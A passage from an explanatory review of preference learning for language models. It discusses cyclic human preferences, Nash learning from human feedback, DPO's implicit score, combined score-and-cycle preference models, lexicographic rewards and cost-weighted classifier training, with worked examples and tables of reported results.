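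Averaging over prompts can also create looping that is absent from each individual prompt. Suppose the answers of models A, B and C score 4, 2 and 0 on hard prompts and equally well on easy ones. Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly on every prompt. If half of the prompts are hard, A beats B 69 per cent of the time overall, B beats C 69 per cent and A beats C 74 per cent. The log-odds around the loop sum to 0.55, and the cyclic share is 4.3 per cent, about the same as the Arena's share before any allowance for noise. Differences in difficulty between prompts could therefore explain the Arena result without a cycle in anyone's preferences.

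Measuring directly whether majority preferences are transitive would need many votes on the same few responses. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) proposes a test that assumes the majorities are not transitive and looks for evidence that they are. If 60 per cent of voters agree with one ranking on each of three pairs, the test needs about 105 votes per pair to reach the 5 per cent significance level. If only 55 per cent agree, it needs about 420.

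Existing work on cycles in preference datasets does not fill this gap:

- *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) looks for cycles among responses from UltraFeedback and another dataset, HelpSteer2, but its judges are language models.
- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples from UltraFeedback's ratings by switching criteria, for example preferring A to B for honesty and B to C for helpfulness. The number of such examples shows how often criteria conflict, not how often people have cyclic preferences.
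- *Skywork-Reward-V2* corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a reward model checked against human judgments. A low cycle rate in the resulting data would partly reflect this cleaning.

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing preference cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. But removing contradictory examples might help a learner that assumes a ranking even if those examples reflected genuine preferences, so the improvement does not show whether the cycles were noise.

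### One person or many

None of these measurements separates cycles within one person from cycles that come from pooling people. In the Jester and Sushi data, however, each person supplied ratings or a ranking, so each person's comparisons are transitive and whatever a single score cannot fit must come from combining people. For the same reason, these datasets could not have revealed a cycle within one person, even if the same people would have produced one when comparing jokes two at a time.

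Researchers looking for cycles in one person's preferences would have to ask the same annotator to compare all three pairs from a set of three responses to one prompt, and repeat the questions to estimate how often she makes mistakes, as Birnbaum proposed for gambles. If each annotator's preferences are transitive but annotators disagree with each other, a separate score for each person or group can represent their preferences, though the developer still has to decide how to combine the scores. If individual annotators have stable cycles, even a personal score will get some of their choices wrong, and only a method that models cycles directly could predict them all.

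## Training experiments with and without scores and cost weights

When preferences form cycles, a developer can train a language model on the preferences instead of on a fitted score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known method of this kind.

### Nash learning

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to the same prompt and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The model is trained as a classifier on recorded choices. Its probabilities for different pairs do not have to be consistent with a single ranking, so it can represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

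The next step is a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its policy's response to the other's, so the two payoffs add to 1. The learner looks for a policy that wins at least half of comparisons against any opponent. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

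Take the earlier cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, as in a noisy game of rock-paper-scissors. Let a policy give the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always gives A, it wins

a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3 = 1/2 + (c − b)/6

of the comparisons. Against an opponent that always gives B it wins 1/2 + (a − c)/6, and against one that always gives C it wins 1/2 + (b − a)/6. For none of these to fall below 1/2, c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, and the solution is to give each response a third of the time.

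To find such a policy, the algorithm draws one response from the model in training and an opposing response from a blend of that model and its starting version. The first response's reward is the probability that people prefer it to the second. Every update therefore still uses a number for each response, but the number depends on the opponent, which changes during training. Against a fixed opponent, a response's win rate would be an ordinary score. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a setting that ranges from drawing opponents from a fixed source to drawing them from the model itself.

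Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a score does. In their example, one group prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, a third prefers C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group is slightly smaller than the other two, A has the highest average win rate, and a model that only maximises the fitted score always gives A. If the first group is slightly larger, the model always gives B. The equilibrium changes gradually as the group's size changes.

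| Size of the three groups | Highest score | Equilibrium: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 35% | A | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

However, as the group that prefers B to A grows, the model oddly gives B less often and C more often, although this group has no preference between C and anything else. This shift is strategic, because B has become a stronger reply to A, and C beats B. The equilibrium avoids a sudden switch, but it doesn't represent each group in proportion to its size.

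It does not always produce variety either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium gives a single response exactly when that response wins a majority against each of the others. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. A response that beats every rival by 51 to 49 would therefore be the only one given.

A model can also win most comparisons with another model and still have a lower average score, even when Bradley–Terry scores fit the preferences exactly. Suppose one model's responses always score 1, while another's score 2 four times out of five and −10 otherwise. The second model averages −0.4 but wins 58 per cent of comparisons with the first. If −10 stands for a dangerous drug interaction, the average score is the better guide, because the win rate counts a disastrous answer as just one loss.

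Munos and colleagues show that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model makes the equilibrium unique, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard concept in game theory for players who choose better options more often but not always. At this equilibrium, a response's probability is proportional to

starting probability × e^(win rate / τ),

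where the win rate is against the trained model's own responses and τ is the weight of the penalty. Ordinary reward-based training leads to the same formula with the reward in place of the win rate. The finished model therefore behaves as if it had maximised a score, but nobody could have written that score down before training, because it depends on the model that training produces.

### The implicit score in direct preference optimisation

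Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model but not without a score. With a reward r and a penalty of weight β, the best policy gives each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = β × ln(trained probability / starting probability) + a constant.

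The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring A to B are then

β × ln(trained A / starting A) − β × ln(trained B / starting B).

DPO adjusts the trained model's probabilities, which replace the reward model, until these log-odds fit the comparisons as well as possible. Suppose that β is 1, that the starting model gives A and B 20 per cent of the time each, and that training changes this to 30 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B. The log-odds are then ln 1.5 − ln 0.5 = ln 3, so the trained model implies that people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time.

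DPO still relies on Bradley–Terry scores, so it cannot fit a cycle any better than a reward model can. Suppose the starting model gives A 80 per cent of the time, and B and C 10 per cent each, while people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. If the data contain every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal and DPO leaves the model unchanged. Yet a model that always gave C would win 62 per cent of comparisons against it. Nash learning with a weak penalty would move the model towards giving each response a third of the time.

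### How far the methods differ

Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. They propose a random process that improves one response at a time. Given a current response x, it draws a replacement y with probability proportional to y's starting probability times the odds that people prefer y to x. Then y becomes the current response, and the step repeats. The trained policy gives each response a probability equal to the share of time the process spends on it in the long run.

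The table shows the results of applying the methods to the three groups above, with sizes of 30, 35 and 35 per cent. The starting model gives each response equally often, and the games and scores use log-odds.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (average log-odds), with a penalty of weight 1 | 34.6% | 32.1% | 33.3% |
| Random process | 34.4% | 32.6% | 33.0% |
| Nash learning, with a penalty of weight 1 | 34.7% | 32.5% | 32.8% |
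| Nash learning on win rates, no penalty | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Score, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows are nearly the same, even though these preferences contain a clear cycle. Koriyama and Liang's explanation is that when the part of the log-odds that no score can fit is small, the random process and a natural algorithm for Nash learning both produce approximately the score-based policy in their first step. The second step makes the main correction for cycles, and later steps add little. They suggest that a developer with limited computing power may get most of the benefit from two rounds of training.

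The process also settles faster when a score fits better. In the example, the best scores differ from each pair's log-odds by 0.69, and the theorem guarantees that each step leaves at most 69 per cent of the remaining distance to the final policy. These mathematical results show when the methods agree, but researchers have to train language models to find out whether modelling cycles improves them.

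### Combining a score with a model of cycles

A preference model that processes responses in pairs needs 10 runs to compare 5 responses with one another, and 4,950 runs to compare 100. The General Preference Model, by Zhang and colleagues, instead processes each response once and represents it as a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, two numbers describe an arrow on a flat surface, and the log-odds of preferring one response to another depend on the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees produce a cycle in which each response beats the next 70 per cent of the time.

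*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this version cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three in a cycle. One arrow beats another only if the other lies within the next half-turn, and no half-turn contains all three arrows of a cycle. The paper's model therefore adds an ordinary score to the arrows. If the fourth response scores 2 and the others score 0, it beats them all, because the sine cannot subtract more than 1. The combined model still processes each response once, and its smallest version outputs three numbers instead of one, so it takes little more compute to run than a reward model.

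They trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons, starting from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. On RewardBench 2, where a model must pick out correct or better answers, the combined model beat the single-score model by 1.7 points at the smaller size and 0.9 points at the larger. They then used each preference model to train a Llama model over three rounds of self-play. The table gives accuracy for RewardBench 2 and, for the other two tests, the trained model's win rate against a version of GPT-4. The last column shows results for a training method that changes the balance between score and arrows from round to round.

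| Test and size of preference model | Single score | Arrows only | Score and arrows | Changing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, 2B | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 | – |
| RewardBench 2, 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 2B | 40.1 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 44.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 8B | 40.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 41.9 |
| Arena-Hard, 2B | 40.9 | 42.1 | 43.6 | 46.8 |
| Arena-Hard, 8B | 43.7 | 41.2 | 44.6 | 44.7 |

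The combined model is usually ahead, but with the larger preference model its margins are about one point or less, and Huang and colleagues report them without error bars. Minor design changes shifted the RewardBench 2 average by up to 1.1 points, sometimes upward. Huang and colleagues stress the combined model's results on questions with several correct answers. The percentages there are consistent with a set of 102 questions. If so, the combined model would lead the single score by two questions at the smaller size and one at the larger. In mathematics, the single score was ahead by 4.4 points at the larger size.

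Cycles also seem unlikely to explain the gains, because none of the three benchmarks measures whether a model handles them correctly. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model separates better answers from worse ones, which a single score could do perfectly. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every model with one fixed opponent, so a single score could represent each response's win rate.

The method with the changing balance gives further reason for doubt. In round t, it multiplies the score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has no weight in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the score always has more than its normal weight. After the first round, this method led the separately trained single score on AlpacaEval by 40.3 to 37.4 per cent with the smaller preference model and 39.8 to 38.9 with the larger. The cyclic part had no weight in that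 round, so it cannot have contributed directly to the lead. Perhaps learning it alongside the score produced a better score, or perhaps doubling the score helped. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule to emphasise the cyclic part first, the final win rate with the larger preference model fell from 41.9 to 38.7 per cent, below the single score's 40.6.

They did test cycles directly on artificial data, using four responses to a prompt. Three formed a cycle, built by switching criteria as in the earlier UltraFeedback examples, and the fourth beat all three. The combined model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a model using arrows alone, so it can represent this pattern. How much that helps depends on how common the pattern is among real responses to one prompt, which existing datasets do not show.

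### Rewards in order of priority

A short list of scores is a middle option between a single score and an unrestricted preference model. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method that learns several rewards and their order of priority from comparisons. The second reward matters only when the difference in the first is below a threshold, which the method also learns. The second reward can therefore affect decisions even though exact ties are rare.

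They tested the method on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first priority was to keep the average white blood cell count above a threshold, and their second was to make the tumour as small as possible. After training on 1,000 comparisons, the ordered rewards predicted 92.4 per cent of new preferences correctly, against 89.1 per cent for a single reward learned from the same comparisons. Treatment policies trained on the ordered rewards beat the simulated clinicians' behaviour in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, against 65.7 per cent for the single reward. But the ordered rewards' accuracy varied by 2.7 points either way over five runs, so their lead in accuracy is uncertain. The simulation also suited the method because the experts had ordered priorities. The advantage shrank when a single reward generated the preferences.

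Real decisions about liver transplants show more clearly what the method adds. Hüyük and colleagues treated each transplant in the United States in 2019 as a preference for the chosen patient over everyone else waiting, which gave 2.45 million comparisons. They measured need by how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and benefit by how many days of life the transplant would add. The single reward gave a day of need the same weight as 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any need. The ordered rewards put need first, so no benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than about 65 days. This matches the transplant system, which offers livers to the sickest patients first, after which clinicians may decline an offer in the hope of a more suitable organ.

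Ignoring small differences can make a ranking circular, however. Suppose patient B would die 40 days sooner than patient A, and patient C 40 days sooner than B, while their benefits are 300 days for A, 200 for B and 100 for C. A and B are close enough in need for benefit to decide, so A ranks above B, and B ranks above C for the same reason. But C would die 80 days sooner than A, which is a large enough difference for need to decide, so C ranks above A. Tversky looked for this pattern in his gambles, and it occurs here even though need and benefit each have a numerical score.

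### Cost weights in training

For yes-or-no decisions, the corresponding question is whether a program needs the relative costs of errors during training. Many developers build these costs into the training loss. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they multiply the loss on pneumonia images by 99. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with training an unweighted network and using the costs only afterwards.

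The later adjustment multiplies the network's probability of pneumonia by 99 and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With two classes, a probability of 10 per cent becomes

(99 × 0.10) / (99 × 0.10 + 0.90) = 92 per cent.

Choosing the class with the higher adjusted probability means treating anyone whose original probability is above 1 per cent, which matches the threshold formula.

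Autor and colleagues trained each version five times and judged both by the weighted loss, which only one version had been trained to minimise. For pneumonia, the unweighted network with adjusted predictions did better in every run and after every pass through the training data. They repeated the comparison with other lung and heart conditions and with photographs from the standard collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each time giving one class 99 times the weight of any other. The value of decisions in the table is the share of correct decisions, weighted by importance.

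| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Value of decisions, weighted training | Value of decisions, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
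| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards reduced the average loss in every case, by 7 per cent for pneumonia, 27 per cent for cats and 15 per cent for maple trees. The decisions improved less, and for two conditions they did not improve at all, because adjusting a probability changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks: learning how likely each condition is, and choosing an output based on what was learned. Weights give a network the right incentive for choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn. Suppose a network gives each X-ray in a set a 30 per cent chance of showing a condition, and could learn to split the set into equal groups at 10 and 50 per cent. In unweighted training, the split lowers the average loss by 0.10. With weights of 99 to 1, scaled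 to average 1, the best output is 98 per cent for the whole set, and 92 and 99 per cent for the two groups. Because the outputs barely change, the loss falls by only 0.008.

This cannot be the full explanation, because the test used the weighted loss, which also places little value on telling 10 per cent from 50. A network that minimised that loss perfectly could not do worse on it than a similar network. The problem must therefore come from imperfect training, and Autor and colleagues accept that their theory describes distortions in the path of training. Weighting also does not weaken every incentive. Splitting a group at 1 per cent into groups at 0.1 and 1.9 per cent lowers the weighted loss slightly more than the unweighted one, and the decision changes near 1 per cent.

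Another possibility is that a weight of 99 makes training depend too heavily on a few images, since only 0.3 per cent of the training images showed pneumonia. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation, that unweighted estimates are less noisy. They argue that unweighted predictions should then be better than weighted ones even without the adjustment, but they were clearly worse. This argument is not conclusive, because unadjusted predictions ignore the costs and could be worse for that reason alone.

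Whatever the cause, the hospital still needs the cost ratio to turn probabilities into decisions, but not to train the network. Hospitals with ratios of 4 and 99 could therefore share one network and adjust its predictions differently. Autor and colleagues note that Elkan suspected in 2001 that costs might matter little in training, and that later work on two-class problems found it more important to use them when deciding. Autor and colleagues' own experiments also show that using costs in training can do harm.

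### Costs taken from annotators' votes

Costs can also differ from one example to the next. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derive them from disagreement between annotators. If 10 annotators all call a comment toxic, a program that disagrees has made a clear mistake. If they split 6 to 4, either answer is defensible. The cost of an error is the size of

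ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)),

which is 2.40 for a unanimous vote and 0.34 for a 6–4 split. They then divide the total cost of a program's errors by the cost of getting everything wrong.

On 1.8 million online comments, a simple program that relied on word frequencies had an ordinary error rate of 5.3 per cent and a cost-weighted error of 1.8 per cent. Both figures describe the same predictions, and the second is lower because most of the errors were on comments that divided the annotators. Cost weighting can also change how programs compare. A fine-tuned language model had a lower ordinary error rate, 4.7 per cent, but its cost-weighted error was also 1.8 per cent, so its advantage was mostly on disputed comments.

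Since the costs were so informative in evaluation, Kang and Mussmann expected them to help in training too. The table compares the cost-weighted error after ordinary training with the error after training that weights each example by its cost. For blood pressure, the cost is the distance from the diagnostic threshold, and for plants it comes from a language model's confidence rating.

| Task | Ordinary error rate | Cost-weighted error, ordinary training | Cost-weighted error, weighted training |
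|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5.3% | 1.76% | 1.79% |
| Injured turkeys | 6.7% | 4.16% | 3.55% |
| High blood pressure | 21.7% | 14.83% | 14.46% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | 11.7% | 10.39% | 11.08% |
| Artificial data | 4.6% | 0.50% | 0.40% |

Weighting helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Among the real tasks, it helped most on turkeys, but even there the confidence intervals overlap. Other ways of using the costs, such as repeating high-cost examples or predicting the cost directly, were no more reliable. Focal loss, which emphasises examples the program predicts with low confidence, did much worse on the real tasks, probably because those examples tend to have low costs.

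Part of the reason may be that weights matter only when a program has to choose between errors. A program that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to make that choice. Kang and Mussmann cite Byrd and Lipton's (2019) finding that the effect of weights fades during training in such cases. The stakes did matter in the earlier example of three clusters of patients, where every available rule made errors.

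Kang and Mussmann suggest that, for weighting to help, the program must also be able to predict from an example's features how costly an error would be. In the artificial data, the features almost completely determined the cost, and weighting reduced the cost-weighted error by 20 per cent. The results on plant photographs also fit this idea. Weighting made the results worse when the network's image features were fixed, but lowered the error from 9.3 to 8.8 per cent when the network could adapt its features to the task. But Kang and Mussmann did not measure how predictable the costs were, so the explanation remains untested.

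The costs themselves may also be wrong. If only two of ten annotators recognised a veiled threat, the comment would count as fairly clearly harmless, and a program that correctly flagged it would receive a substantial penalty. Kang and Mussmann warn that low agreement may reflect who the annotators are, and recommend checking whether it is concentrated in comments about particular groups. An unsuitable cost would mislead even a developer who used it only to evaluate programs.
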